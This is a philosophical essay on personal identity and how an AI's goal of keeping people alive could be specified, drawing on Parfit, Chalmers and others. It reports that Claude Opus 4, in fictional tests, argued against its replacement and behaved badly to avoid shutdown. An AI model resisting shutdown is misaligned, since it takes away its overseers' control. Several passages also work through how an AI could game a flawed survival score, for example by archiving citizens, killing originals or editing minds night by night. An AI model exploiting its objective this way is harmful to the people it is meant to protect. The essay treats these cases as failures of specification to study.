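The difference between requiring a reliable cause and accepting any cause matters when an AI has to treat patients. Suppose 100 people are dying and the AI's only scanner produces an accurate emulation one time in ten. Under the Widest version, using it would save about ten people. Under the Wide version, it would save none, because even the accurate emulations have an unreliable cause. Parfit compares an accurate result from an unreliable machine to a drug that rarely works but completely cures a few patients,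 and nobody would say those patients were still ill. His comparison is persuasive here, because a designer can make the AI account for the ninety failures without counting the ten successes as failures too.

### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers gives an argument that no choice of cause can rescue the emulation. Suppose someone uploaded Dave yesterday without harming his brain. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave goes home to Dave's house and friends, and it is natural to think that he has a right to them which DigiDave lacks. The obvious explanation is that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. Chalmers continues:

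1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not identical to Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not identical to Dave in destructive uploading.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.

The reason to accept the second premise is that the computer, the program and the memories are the same in both cases. The only difference is that in one case somebody has destroyed a brain in another room, and it is hard to see how this could turn a copy of Dave into Dave.

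On the closest-continuer theory, which Robert Nozick developed, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided it is closely related enough. Dave's closest continuer is BioDave, the biological original, while he is alive, and DigiDave, the emulation, if BioDave dies. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on something outside the survivor. A worse consequence is that an AI whose goal uses this theory has no reason to spare BioDave once it has an emulation. While both beings are running, the AI gets its point for Dave because BioDave exists. If it kills BioDave, DigiDave becomes the closest continuer and the AI gets the point for him instead, so its score never falls.

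Rejecting the first premise doesn't help much. BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave as DigiDave does, so if DigiDave is identical to Dave, BioDave must be too. The two would then be identical to each other, even though one may be eating lunch while the other is reading a book. Chalmers thinks the optimist does better to treat the upload as fission, in which Dave survives as both without being identical to either. How a goal should count two survivors is a separate problem, but if one is enough for a full score, this reply also makes BioDave expendable.

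The argument is weaker than it looks if the designer cares about survival rather than strict identity. BioDave's right to the house shows only that somebody has to own it and that he is the obvious choice. A law could give it to him even if Dave had survived equally well as DigiDave. Chalmers also argues for optimism about uploading from a case in which the brain is replaced gradually.

### People as types

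Walker thinks both sides are right about different things. The word "the" appears about twenty times on a page of English, but in another sense it is only one word. The twenty printed words are tokens, and the word they have in common is a type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is a lost token, but the play still exists because other tokens do. Walker proposes that, similarly, each body or computer is a token that embodies an abstract person-type.

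The distinction between types and tokens makes "DigiDave is not identical to Dave" ambiguous. The premise is true if it means that DigiDave is a different token, and in that sense a destructive upload destroys the original. It is false if it means that he is a different type, because the type survives the upload. Walker's account explains why BioDave seems to have the better claim to be Dave, since he is the same token and the same type. It also explains why someone might reluctantly give up their body to avoid a stroke but not to save a few weeks on a spaceship.

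Parfit points out that a type, in one sense of the word, is an abstract entity like a number, and would outlast the destruction of the universe. An AI that valued the existence of person-types in that sense would fully achieve its goal even if it killed everyone. This proposal for R is therefore incomplete unless the goal also requires that each type has at least one token.

It would also have to specify which changes a type allows. The text of *Hamlet* stays much the same, but a man of fifty differs enormously from the boy he was at eight. If a person-type is an exact mental organisation, nobody keeps the same type overnight. If it is looser, the natural definition uses overlapping chains of connectedness, which brings the designer back to psychological continuity. Parfit prefers to avoid types for a related reason. He imagines loving a woman named Mary Smith who gets a new body from a replicator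 every year, and says he would love a particular individual with a continuous history, not a type she happened to embody.

Walker's proposal is a form of the pattern view, on which a person survives wherever something reproduces the right mental organisation, whatever it runs on. Chalmers's molecule-for-molecule twin is a problem for the simplest form of this view, since the twin has the right organisation but is somebody else. A causal requirement excludes the twin, because his memories don't come from Chalmers's experiences. If an AI generated minds at random until one happened to match a dead citizen's, the requirement would exclude that mind too. A designer who wants uploads to count as survival, but not lookalikes, therefore needs a causal requirement, even if it is a very permissive one.

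### Running, paused and on file

An AI that has scanned a citizen's brain doesn't have to start the emulation. Whether the citizen still exists while the scan is stored on a disk depends on what state a mind has to be in to count as existing.

- A running mind has mental processes under way. This includes a citizen eating breakfast and an emulation that a computer is executing.
- A paused mind has stopped, but the whole system is still there and would carry on from the same point if someone restarted it. An emulation on a halted computer with its memory intact is paused.
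- A record is information from which someone could build a mind. A stack of images of brain slices is a record, because somebody would still have to trace the neurons, model them and start the model.

The boundary between a pause and a record is not sharp. If an engineer copies a halted emulation to a disk and switches off the computer, restarting it might take ten minutes, but the disk is as inert as a box of photographs. Records also vary in how much a builder has to add. Chalmers considers a superintelligent AI that reconstructs Einstein from scans, writings, video and other people's testimony. If the emulation "remembered" a conversation because the AI had read about it, it would be like the climber who seems to remember the shout, and this would not be memory under the Narrow version of Parfit's criterion.

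Psychological continuity doesn't settle whether a person exists while their scan is in storage, because it relates one person to another and a disk isn't a person. In the teletransporter story that Walker quotes from Parfit, the information takes three minutes to travel from Earth to Mars. Even someone who is certain that the traveller survives has to decide whether he exists during those three minutes. Parfit raises a similar question about a watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. It could be said to exist in a disassembled state, or to stop existing and later start again. Reid would reject the second option, since he held that identity presupposes continued existence.

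For most purposes, which view is correct doesn't matter, because the owner gets the watch back either way. But it matters to an AI that checks on people every year, because it has to enter a number for the years in between. Suppose there are 1,000 citizens and 100 yearly checks. If the AI leaves them in their bodies and they live another forty years on average, the total across all checks is about 40,000. If it scans them all before the first check, never starts an emulation and counts records as continuers, the total is 100,000, the maximum. Running the emulations couldn't raise the total and would risk accidents, so the AI archives everyone and reports no deaths, even though no citizen has another thought for a century.

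Walker's comparison with literature makes it easy to mistake a stored scan for a person's continued existence. A copy of *Hamlet* that nobody opens is still a good token of the play, and by the same standard a file that nobody runs would be a good token of a citizen. But people want to live their own lives, while all they want of a play is that it be available. Walker treats backups mainly as a way to get a person running again after an accident, which is a much better use for them.

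A designer could reward the total time for which each citizen has a running continuer. This would be more sensible than counting only minds that are running when the AI checks, which would exclude patients under deep anaesthesia and might lead the AI to ban surgery on the day of the check. Storage alone would add no reward, but the AI would still have a reason to make and protect backups, because they would increase the chance of more running time later. It could store people through a disaster and restart them afterwards. The goal would also need a deadline, or something else that discouraged delay. Otherwise the AI could postpone restarting people forever because computers would keep improving.

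Deleting a scan that nobody will ever restart does not count as a loss under the AI's goal, even though the stored person could in principle live again. Someone might object that this undervalues stored people, but an AI that did not intend to restart anyone would already have done the harm before it deleted the files.

Old backups raise another problem. Parfit describes sleeping pills that leave a person awake for an hour but erase their memory of the second half of it. Restoring last night's backup would cause a similar but longer loss, of up to a day. He thinks a brief loss like this hardly matters, but that a replica who separated from someone forty years ago is much less like ordinary survival. The score used so far compares each later being only with the person who existed when the AI started work. An AI that started work when a woman was thirty could therefore scan her then, let her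 die at seventy and start an emulation from the original scan. The emulation would be a perfect continuer of the woman at thirty, so the AI would lose no points for discarding the next forty years of marriage, work and friendship. To prevent this, the goal would have to compare each continuer with the most recent stage of the person's life.

### Preserved brains

People can already choose to have their brains preserved, which leaves them as something between a paused mind and a record. Technicians use chemicals, cold or both to preserve the brain's structure around the time of death, in the hope that someone can eventually revive the person. Nobody has been revived this way.

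In 2026 some supporters of brain preservation argued that it could reduce existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, by making people less desperate for AI to cure diseases quickly. Preserved brains would still not be safe if AI killed everyone. For example, a man might expect to live another 30 years without advanced AI, or 600 if developers build it now and it goes well. If he cares only about the length of his own life, he should prefer to rush as long as the chance of AI killing him is below 95%, because 5% of 600 is 30. If he can have his brain preserved, and would have a one in four chance of being revived for 600 years if developers wait, then waiting gives him an expected 30 + 150 = 180 years. He should then prefer to rush only if the risk is below 70%.

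The man gains the 150 extra years only if the revived person is him. Supporters say that memory and personality lie mainly in the pattern of connections between neurons, and that scanning a preserved brain may be the easiest way to bring someone back. If so, they must accept either psychological continuity with any reliable cause or the pattern view. Under a brain-based criterion, the upload would be someone else, who would get the extra years, and the man's limit would go back up to 95%.

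Repairing and restarting the original brain, however, would be like waking up after a long coma, according to Chalmers, and a brain theorist could agree. Preservation is therefore a better choice for people who are unsure about identity if the brain could still be restarted. A method that makes restarting impossible leaves them only uploading. Both forms of the argument require only that the person who eventually wakes up is the one who died, not that the stored brain counts as a living person.

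### Model weights

AI companies now face a version of the question about their own systems. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model responds. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was its first model to go through a full retirement under these commitments.

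Anthropic gives several reasons for storing its models. Some users value particular models, and researchers can learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement, and behaved badly when it had no other way to avoid shutdown. Anthropic lists the welfare of the models last and calls it the most speculative reason. It doesn't claim that its models are conscious or that storage keeps them alive. It describes the promise as a low-cost step that avoids "irreversibly closing any doors".

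The commitment preserves someone only if the pattern view is right. The company could load the weights onto new chips and would consider the result the same model. The weights preserve what Walker calls a type, so no particular piece of hardware has to survive, just as no particular copy of *Hamlet* does.

Stored weights do not preserve the individual instances of a model. Many instances run at the same time, each in its own conversation, and the weights don't change to record what was said. A response on the blog thezvi to the commitment to preserve weights calls current models stateless and "cloned and then killed off a billion times a day". If a model's mind is the character shared by all those conversations, the weights may capture most of it. If each conversation has a separate mind, keeping the weights does about as much for that mind as keeping a scan of a person made before the conversation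 began. Preserving the conversation would also require storing its text, and perhaps the model's internal state.

Weights that nobody is running are also only a record. A reader of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggested restarting old models from time to time, arguing that this would better satisfy their interest in self-preservation. Whether it would depends on what interest a model has, if any. Storing the weights might be enough for an interest in remaining available, but a model with an interest in continuing to think would need to be run.

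## Change by small steps: replacing neurons and editing character

Many people who would refuse a destructive upload, which replaces the whole brain at once, are less troubled by the idea of swapping their neurons for artificial ones over several years. According to *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024), gradual replacement and uploading are the two routes to the most radical enhancements that transhumanists hope for. An AI could also change a mind's contents gradually, by altering a few memories and traits each night. Either gradual process might eventually amount to a death, even though no single step looks like one.

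### Dave in a hundred steps

Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left. If Dave₀ is Dave before the process starts and Daveₙ is the system after *n* months, the argument runs:

1. For every *n* below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is identical to Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.
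3. So Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.

The second premise only applies the transitivity of identity repeatedly, so critics usually attack the first. They then have to say in which month Dave died. Whichever month they choose, Chalmers can divide that month's 1% into smaller replacements and ask again, until they have to claim that replacing one neuron can kill somebody. If it can, ordinary cell death might have killed some of us without our noticing, since people lose neurons throughout their lives.

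A critic could instead say that Dave dies gradually, with each Daveₙ surviving to a large degree as the next one and to a smaller degree as later ones. Chalmers sees no clear reason to say that Dave is slowly dying when he might simply still be there. He adds that the matter in everyone's brain is replaced over the years, so the same reasoning might imply that everyone is slowly dying. This second point doesn't affect a critic who cares about keeping the same cells, because a neuron can exchange its atoms and still be the same neuron. Parfit mentions that the body replaces its cells several times in a life, except for some brain cells.

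Chalmers also predicts that if gradual replacement happens, most people will become convinced that their friends and relatives survive it. He is probably right, but their conviction would be poor evidence of survival. Each new circuit works exactly as the old tissue did, so Dave₁₀₀ will insist that he is Dave whether or not he is.

In his other argument, Dave stays awake during the replacement, which takes a few hours. Replacing a neuron or a small group of neurons won't interrupt Dave's consciousness from one moment to the next. If it is continuous from moment to moment, it is continuous throughout, so there is a single stream of consciousness. If there is a single stream, Dave survives.

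The claim that a single stream of consciousness is enough for survival implies more than many optimists want. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) adapts a case from Williams in which a surgeon operates on a conscious man who is in pain. One switch removes the man's memories, a second gives him apparent memories of Napoleon's life and a third gives him Napoleon's character. He may be in too much pain to notice any of this. If the claim is right, he survives as someone who believes he is Napoleon. Williams would accept that result, but a designer who relied on an unbroken stream would leave everything else in a citizen's mind unprotected. Chalmers says the case for survival is especially strong when other kinds of psychological continuity accompany the stream, and here they don't.

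### Whether slow replacement is safer than a scan

If Dave can survive having his neurons replaced over several hours, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over minutes or seconds. Chalmers uses this to argue that Dave would also survive an instant destructive upload. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate systems, which are partly neurons and partly silicon, are vital to carrying a person from one brain to the other, and an instant upload has no such systems.

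Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that nobody can consistently trust the slow method and reject the scan. They link the two through an imagined procedure in which artificial neurons first learn what each natural neuron does and then all take over at the flip of a switch:

$$\text{scan-and-copy}\;\sim\;\text{instant replacement}\;\sim\;\text{gradual replacement}$$

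The symbol ~ means that if a person survives one procedure, they survive the other.

For the first link, Wiley and Koene suppose that engineers use the scan to build a physical brain of artificial neurons, identical atom for atom to the one that instant replacement would produce. The remaining difference is that the brain built from the scan may be across the room. But in-place replacement also moves each neuron's function, by roughly 10 to 100 microns, because an artificial neuron can't occupy the same space as a natural one. Anyone who thinks distance matters must either name a distance at which survival suddenly fails or say that identity fades with distance. In the second case, one of two indistinguishable brains might be 80% the original person and the other 30%. Wiley and Koene find both options indefensible and conclude that distance is irrelevant.

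That seems right, although one of their supporting points fails. They add up the tiny jumps across billions of neurons, get hundreds or thousands of kilometres, and ask what difference a few metres across a room could make. Counted the same way, moving the functions of 86 billion neurons five metres adds up to 430 million kilometres.

Wiley and Koene defend the second link in a similar way. Replacing every neuron in 100 days would take about 10,000 replacements a second, and doing it in one day about a million. A critic has to say how fast is too fast, or explain how a slower procedure could put more of the original person into an identical brain. Some people prefer the slow method because they think it preserves the stream of consciousness, a position Wiley returns to in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*. Wiley and Koene reply that nobody has explained why a stream should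 depend on speed when the result is the same, and that there may be no such stream.

The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, or sorites. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough of them leaves a single grain, which isn't a heap. Wiley and Koene deny that their argument makes the same mistake. They say everyone agrees that a heap differs from a grain, whereas people disagree about whether the fast and slow procedures differ. This is a fair answer to someone who merely assumes a difference, but not to someone who has a separate reason to think that a scan produces only a copy, such as BioDave's better claim to be Dave.

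In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber rejects the second link. He thinks it is reasonable to believe that people can survive gradual replacement but not instant replacement or a scan. A car is still the same car after years of repairs, but if a mechanic throws out every part and assembles the same model from new ones, the owner has a new car. Weber attributes the difference to immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its own later states. New parts don't count toward this until the object has incorporated them, which takes time.

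He illustrates this with an object that has 100 parts and needs three units of time to incorporate a new one. If someone replaces one part per unit, then after ten units 3 parts are still new and 97% of the parts producing the object's next state are old or incorporated. At five replacements per unit the figure is 85%, and at ten it is 70%, even though by then none of the object's first 100 parts remain. If someone replaces all 100 at once, it is zero. For *N* parts, *r* replacements per unit of time and an incorporation time of *k*, the level settles at

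$$L = 1-\frac{rk}{N}\qquad (rk\le N).$$

Suppose a brain needed one day to incorporate an artificial neuron. The 100-day procedure would then keep *L* at about 99%, while the one-day procedure would reduce it to zero. If incorporation took one second, even the one-day procedure would keep *L* above 99.99%. On Weber's account, a silicon neuron becomes an old part by actively contributing to the brain's work, and it is hard to say whether that would take a month or a fraction of a second. A designer would need to know how long it takes to set a speed limit on replacement.

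Weber claims only that preferring the slow method can be reasonable, and he shows that it can. He also exposes a weakness in the appeal to identical products, because whether something is the same object depends on its causal history as well as its present structure. But to apply his point about cars to people, he needs the premise that a person survives only if the same mental hardware survives. Parfit would reject that premise because he thinks the cause of psychological continuity hardly matters.

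A stricter critic would reject the slow method too. Wang (2026) argues that consciousness is deeply embedded in the physical conditions that produce it, so even if an upload were conscious, its consciousness would belong to somebody else. If that applies to Dave₁₀₀, Chalmers's first premise must be false for at least one month, or neither clearly true nor clearly false for a stretch of months.

This dispute affects one of the main attractions of a brain-based goal: an AI has no substitute for Ruth's own brain. If a brain remains the same brain while its parts are replaced, the AI can build a substitute inside her head, neuron by neuron, without lowering its score. To prevent this, a designer would have to require the original neurons, but then the AI would count a patient as dead once enough of their damaged tissue had been replaced with artificial parts.

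### Three spectra

Chalmers's 100 stages happen one after another. Parfit instead considers ranges of alternative operations. Each operation is almost the same as its neighbours in the range, and a patient undergoes only one.

- In the psychological spectrum, a surgeon leaves the patient's brain in place and flips some number of switches. Each switch replaces a few memories and traits with Napoleon's.
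- In the physical spectrum, scientists replace some percentage of the patient's cells with exact duplicates, all in one operation.
- In the combined spectrum, the new cells are unlike the old ones. They come from a record of the actress Greta Garbo at the age of 30, so each operation makes the patient less like himself in both body and mind. At the far end, the scientists destroy him completely and build a replica of Garbo.

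The far end of the physical spectrum differs from Dave's hundredth month because everything is replaced in one operation, which breaks physical continuity, as teletransportation does. Parfit says that physical continuity is unbroken if a person's cells change through a long series of small repairs while the brain and body keep working. Someone who holds the physical criterion can therefore reject the link between gradual and instant replacement for much the same reason as Weber.

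In either of the first two spectra, one could say that the patient survives every operation. Keeping the brain would be enough for survival in the psychological spectrum, and keeping memory and character would be enough in the physical one. Parfit thinks most people find survival the least implausible answer for the physical spectrum. That answer fails in the combined spectrum, because nobody can seriously claim that a man survives when scientists destroy him and build Greta Garbo out of new matter.

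One response is that there must be a sharp boundary, a number of replaced cells beyond which someone else wakes up instead of the patient. Parfit finds it hard to believe that a difference of a few cells could decide whether the patient lives or dies, especially since no experiment could locate the boundary. In the physical spectrum, every patient would wake up inclined to think he was the original. In the combined spectrum, some patient would be the first to deny it, but we would have no reason to trust his opinion. Some philosophers, whom Weber calls epistemicists, accept sharp but unknowable boundaries even for heaps, so the view is at least consistent.

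Parfit prefers to call the boundary vague. In the middle of the spectrum, he thinks, "Will I survive?" is an empty question, because someone who knows which cells the scientists will replace, and which memories and traits will remain, already knows everything there is to know. Weber suggests a similar view of immanent causation, with full survival above some threshold and borderline cases only below it. Vagueness fits how people think about heaps and nations but, as Williams objected, not how they think about their own future pain.

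Survival could also come in degrees, so that the patient partly survives a middle operation. Parfit notes that this sounds odd, because a person who is fully conscious of agony does not seem able to be partly the patient. Weber offers a psychological explanation of why vague survival seems odd, and it may extend to partial survival. People imagine their futures from the inside, and nobody can imagine having a borderline case of an experience. If he is right, the oddness is not much evidence against either view. He does not show that such cases are real, and his argument doesn't require it.

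A designer can't stay neutral about this by scoring survival as 1 or 0, because that score has a sharp boundary whether or not survival does. If 4,000 direct connections a day is normal and the threshold is half, a patient who keeps 2,000 counts as alive and one who keeps 1,999 counts as dead. Parfit allows that people might draw an arbitrary line like this for tidiness, but he says it would be irrational to treat the case on one side as being as good as ordinary survival and the next case as being as bad as death. An AI maximising the score would do that, making enormous efforts to save the 2,000th connection and none to save the 2,001st.

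### Forty-four nights

An AI can also stay above the threshold by spreading its changes out. Suppose it aims to replace the grieving widow's memories and character with those of a cheerful stranger. Doing this in one night would leave her with almost no connections to the day before, so an AI whose goal requires psychological continuity would count it as a death. But the AI could instead replace a tenth of her memories, intentions and traits each night with an equal number of the stranger's. Every morning she would then have 3,600 of the usual 4,000 connections to the previous day, far more than the 2,000 she needs.

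If each night's tenth comes evenly from old and new material, the share of her original connections left after *k* edits is 0.9ᵏ:

$$0.9^{6}\approx 0.531,\qquad 0.9^{7}\approx 0.478,\qquad 0.9^{43}\approx 0.0108,\qquad 0.9^{44}\approx 0.0097.$$

After 7 edits, fewer than half of her original connections remain. After 44 edits, about 39 of 4,000 remain, which is less than 1%. Every pair of neighbouring days still passes the test, so psychological continuity never breaks. The AI has replaced her whole character but still records her as alive.

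The criterion would allow the AI to finish in fewer than forty-four nights. If it always removed original material first, it would finish in ten. If it kept only half her connections each night, the minimum allowed, less than 1% of the original connections would be left after seven nights.

Requiring continuity to have its normal cause doesn't clearly stop this either. This requirement rules out tampering that makes radical and unwanted changes, but no single edit is radical, and after a few weeks the woman may have enough of the stranger's cheerfulness to want the rest.

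Chalmers accepts something close to this result. He says that if someone overhauled his cognitive system one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage, it would be reasonable to hold that he had survived. He was thinking of cognitive enhancement, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the changes being improvements.

The argument about the widow has the same form as the argument about Dave. In both, each stage continues the one before, so the last stage continues the first. But there is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. Dave₁₀₀ has the same memories, plans and character as Dave, while the cheerful woman has almost nothing in common with the widow. Much of the appeal of gradual replacement may come from what it preserves from beginning to end, and comparing only neighbouring stages can't show whether anything has lasted that long.

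Parfit compares chains like this to ancestry. The birds outside his window are his relatives in the same sense as his children are, because he and the birds have a common ancestor. But if he left money to his relatives, the birds would hardly be entitled to equal shares. Similarly, the cheerful woman may be continuous with the widow in the same sense as the widow's self of the next morning, but that doesn't give the widow equal reason to care about both. Parfit argues that connectedness matters as well as continuity. On his view, the AI has preserved the widow's continuity but destroyed her connectedness to the cheerful woman.

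### Three repairs, tested on ordinary lives

The goal had to compare people with their most recent stage to stop the AI from replacing them with old backups, but this rule also lets the AI edit the widow night by night. The obvious fix is to compare the edited woman with the widow as she was when the AI started work, but that would remove the protection against old backups.

A designer could also limit how much a mind may change in a given time, or require that the person direct the change. Any of these rules would count the widow as lost under the nightly editing as first described. The rules also have to give sensible results for people no AI has edited.

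Suppose a girl is six when the AI starts work, and each year she loses a tenth of her remaining connections to that day. These figures are invented, but they make her loss follow the same mathematical pattern as the widow's, with years in place of nights. Her connections fall below half their original number at thirteen and below 1% at fifty. The table shows whether each rule would count people as surviving.

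| What R requires | The girl growing up | Dementia | A sudden religious conversion | Nightly editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the normal number of connections from each day to the next | Survives | Survives until a late stage | Usually survives | Survives |
| Half the normal number of connections to the starting day | Dead at thirteen | Dead once half are gone | Survives if enough memories and traits remain | Dead after a week |
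| No more than a tenth lost in any year | Survives | Dead if it progresses faster than this | Dead if it changes more than a tenth | Dead after two nights |
| The person directs every major change | Dead | Dead | Depends on how it happened | Dead, unless the AI edits her wishes first |

A fixed starting point would give the AI a reason to stop the girl from growing up. This is absurd, since her parents don't mourn her on her thirteenth birthday. Wiley and Koene take the ordinary view that a man of eighty may have kept nothing of his childhood identity but has still survived completely, because children don't die to produce adults. Moving the starting point forward each year would avoid the absurdity, but it would only limit the rate of change.

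A rate limit handles the girl's case better, but only if it is loose enough to allow for the changes of childhood. With a limit of 10% a year, the AI may still turn the widow into the cheerful stranger if it takes at least 44 years. A limit of 2% would raise the minimum to 228 years, which might be enough protection for people with ordinary lifespans, but the AI would count the girl as dead within a year. The designer could set different limits for children and adults. Even then, an AI that keeps people alive for many centuries could eventually replace everyone, and it would be hard to say whether this was worse than how they would have changed anyway over that time.

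Religious conversion is a harder case for a rate limit. Suppose a man joins a strict religious community after one weekend and gives up his career, most of his opinions and half of his friends. If this changes a quarter of his psychological connections, he has broken the limit, and the AI has a reason to keep him away from the community that weekend or to spread his conversion over about three years. That would be outrageous interference. People do say that a convert is "not the same person", but Parfit points out that someone may say this about himself after marrying without thinking that he has died. Parfit also mentions a view on which some changes of character do end a person, but a designer who adopted it would have to explain why the convert is still married to his wife.

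A designer could borrow Weber's idea of incorporation and limit how much of a mind is new at any one time. A belief might become the convert's own after he has lived with it, argued about it and fitted it to the rest of his life. This explains why six weeks of nightly edits seems worse than the same changes over forty years. If a new trait took thirty days to settle, only about 4% of the widow's mind would have settled at any point late in the process. But the man's conversion would still fail this test at first, and an AI could make its edits settle faster by editing how critically the widow examines them.

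Requiring the person to direct the change seems to come closer to explaining what is wrong with editing the widow. She didn't choose to become cheerful, whereas a woman who spends years in therapy to overcome grief chooses to change. But a six-year-old doesn't direct her own adolescence, and a convert may say that he came to believe against his will. If either of them survives, a person can survive a change without directing it.

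The requirement also has a loophole with the same structure as the original problem. On the first few nights, the AI could edit only the widow's attitude to being edited. She would then approve the next change, and the resulting woman would approve the one after that. By the forty-fourth night, the person giving approval would have less than 1% of the widow's original connections. To close the loophole, the designer would have to require approval from someone whose wishes the AI hadn't altered.

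Dementia is difficult for all these rules because it is a real loss that nobody has caused on purpose. A day-to-day test detects it very late. A patient who keeps nearly everything from one day to the next will pass until she has fewer than half the normal number of connections, so until then the AI gains nothing for her by treating the disease. A test against a fixed starting point detects the loss much sooner and gives the AI a reason to treat her early. But it also counts her as dead once she has lost half of what she started with, and after that this part of the goal gives the AI no reason to keep her alive unless it can restore what she has lost. That is hard to accept if, as McMahan argued, she could reasonably fear pain she will feel at a later stage. A rate limit would need to count only losses, because otherwise the AI would have a reason to withhold a drug that restored her memory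 in a week.

Applying the stricter test only to changes that the AI makes would be more promising. A day-to-day test would decide whether people survive ordinary life, while the AI would compare the combined result of its own edits with the last stage it hadn't altered. The girl could grow up, the man could convert, and the AI would lose its point for the widow after a week. Treating dementia would need its own reward. This arrangement is better supported as a safeguard than as a theory of identity. Grief and forty years might change the widow as much as the AI did, and it is strange to say that she died in one case and not the other.

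The AI would also have to know which changes it had caused. If it tutored the girl every day from age six to eighteen, choosing her books and answering her questions, it might shape her character more than 44 nights of surgery would.

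## Copies and mergers: how many people the goal counts

An AI that edits the widow may change who she is, but there is still one woman afterward. Copying and merging also change the number of people. If an AI makes three of someone and then deletes two, it has to record how many people died, and philosophers' theories imply answers from none to three.

### Two halves of one brain

The standard case comes from the philosopher David Wiggins, and Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) made it famous. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a different body that has no brain. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. Parfit assumes the two halves are exactly alike, so neither person has a better claim to be the original man.

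People have survived the destruction of half their brain. The man would therefore presumably survive if the surgeons transplanted one half and the other half died. It is hard to see how he could fail to survive because the second transplant also worked. As Parfit puts it, "How could a double success be a failure?" But the man can't be only one of the two people, since nothing favours either of them. He can't be both either, at least on the usual understanding of identity:

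$$\text{left}=\text{man},\qquad \text{right}=\text{man}\ \vdash\ \text{left}=\text{right}$$

The two could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met, so the conclusion looks false.

Identity is one-to-one, but one person can be psychologically continuous with many people. Brain continuity has the same problem when a brain is divided, because each half continues part of the original. Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters in survival. A designer who wants to use an identity criterion for R still has to say what happened to the man whose brain was divided.

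This example is closer to what an AI might do. Nora is already an emulation. Assume that emulations are conscious and that moving them between computers doesn't kill them. One Monday, the AI pauses Nora, copies her state onto three identical new computers, wipes the old computer and starts all three copies. Nora-1, Nora-2 and Nora-3 spend the week in different places. The next Monday, the AI deletes Nora-2 and Nora-3.

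### Ruling out branching

The first answer is that nobody survives branching. In Parfit's 1971 version, psychological continuity makes X and Y the same person only if neither has a rival, meaning someone else who is alive at the same time as one of them and psychologically continuous with the other. Nora-1 is continuous with Nora, but she has a rival in Nora-2, who is alive at the same time and also continuous with Nora. So Nora-1 isn't Nora, and by the same reasoning neither are the others. On this view, Nora stopped existing on the first Monday and three new people began to exist.

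The main objection is that Nora's survival then depends on what happens on other computers. If the second and third computers had failed to start, she would have lived. Someone could steal her file, start it secretly on another continent and end her existence without touching the computer she runs on. An auditor could not confirm that any citizen was still alive without searching every computer in the world.

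Williams used the possibility of branching against psychological criteria in general. Suppose a living man is psychologically continuous with Guy Fawkes, who died in 1606. If one man could be, so could two, and they couldn't both be Fawkes. Williams held that we should assert an important judgement in one case and deny it in another only if our grounds differ in an important way. Our grounds are the same whether there is one man or two, so he concluded that even the one man isn't Fawkes. Parfit accepts the principle but concludes from it instead that each of the two men has a relation to Fawkes that is as good as survival.

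Some critics of uploading go further and treat the mere possibility of a second copy as proof that no upload preserves anyone. Wiley and Koene answer that gradual replacement could also leave the original brain intact, so the possibility of duplication can't show that either method is safer. A non-branching clause applies only when a mind actually branches, so a designer could adopt it and still count an ordinary destructive upload as survival.

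The clause is also easy to program wrongly. The obvious version gives Nora a point at each check if exactly one continuer is running. She then scores 0 during the week with three Noras and 1 again once the AI has deleted two of them, so the AI would gain by killing the extra Noras. This version also breaks the transitivity of identity, as Locke's memory rule did. It counts Nora as the same person as Nora-1 a month later, and that later Nora-1 as the same person as Nora-1 in the first week, but it doesn't count Nora as the same person as Nora-1 in the first week. To avoid this, the AI has to check whether a continuer has ever had a rival, not just whether it has one now.

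### Choosing the closest

The closest-continuer theory tries to pick one later being as the original person, so it helps only if one is closer than the others. Walker notes that it gives no way to choose among equal copies. The three Noras are exactly alike when they start, so none is closest and, on this theory, Nora does not survive. The AI could hold a lottery, but Walker says this would show that the copies themselves don't differ in any way that could settle the matter.

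An AI could break the tie in a worse way, by erasing one childhood memory from Nora-2 and another from Nora-3 before starting them. Nora-1 would then be slightly closer to the original than either of them, so on this theory the AI would have saved Nora's life by damaging two other people. It is very hard to believe that Nora's survival in one computer could depend on whether her copies in other computers had lost a memory.

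The AI could also leave one of the three Noras on the old computer. A designer who counted hardware as part of closeness would say that this one was Nora and the other two were new people. If the AI deleted those two a week later, the designer would count two deaths and say that Nora had survived.

### More than one person all along

David Lewis tried to keep both common sense and the logic of identity. On his account, a person is a largest possible collection of short-lived stages, such as Nora on Sunday afternoon, that all stand in relation R to one another. Nora-1 on Wednesday and Nora-2 on Wednesday are not related in this way, so they belong to different people, but each is related to Nora on Sunday. Three people therefore existed before the copying and shared all their stages up to the first Monday, like three bus routes that use the same road out of town.

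On this account, three people exist both before and after the AI copies Nora. It is therefore consistent to say that copying her neither kills nor creates anyone, and that deleting Nora-2 and Nora-3 kills two people.

A drawback of Lewis's account is that the number of people in a room on Sunday depends on what an AI does on Monday. Lewis reduces this problem by counting people who share a stage as one for everyday purposes. Parfit observes that, on Lewis's account, the "one person" who is going to divide is still really more than one.

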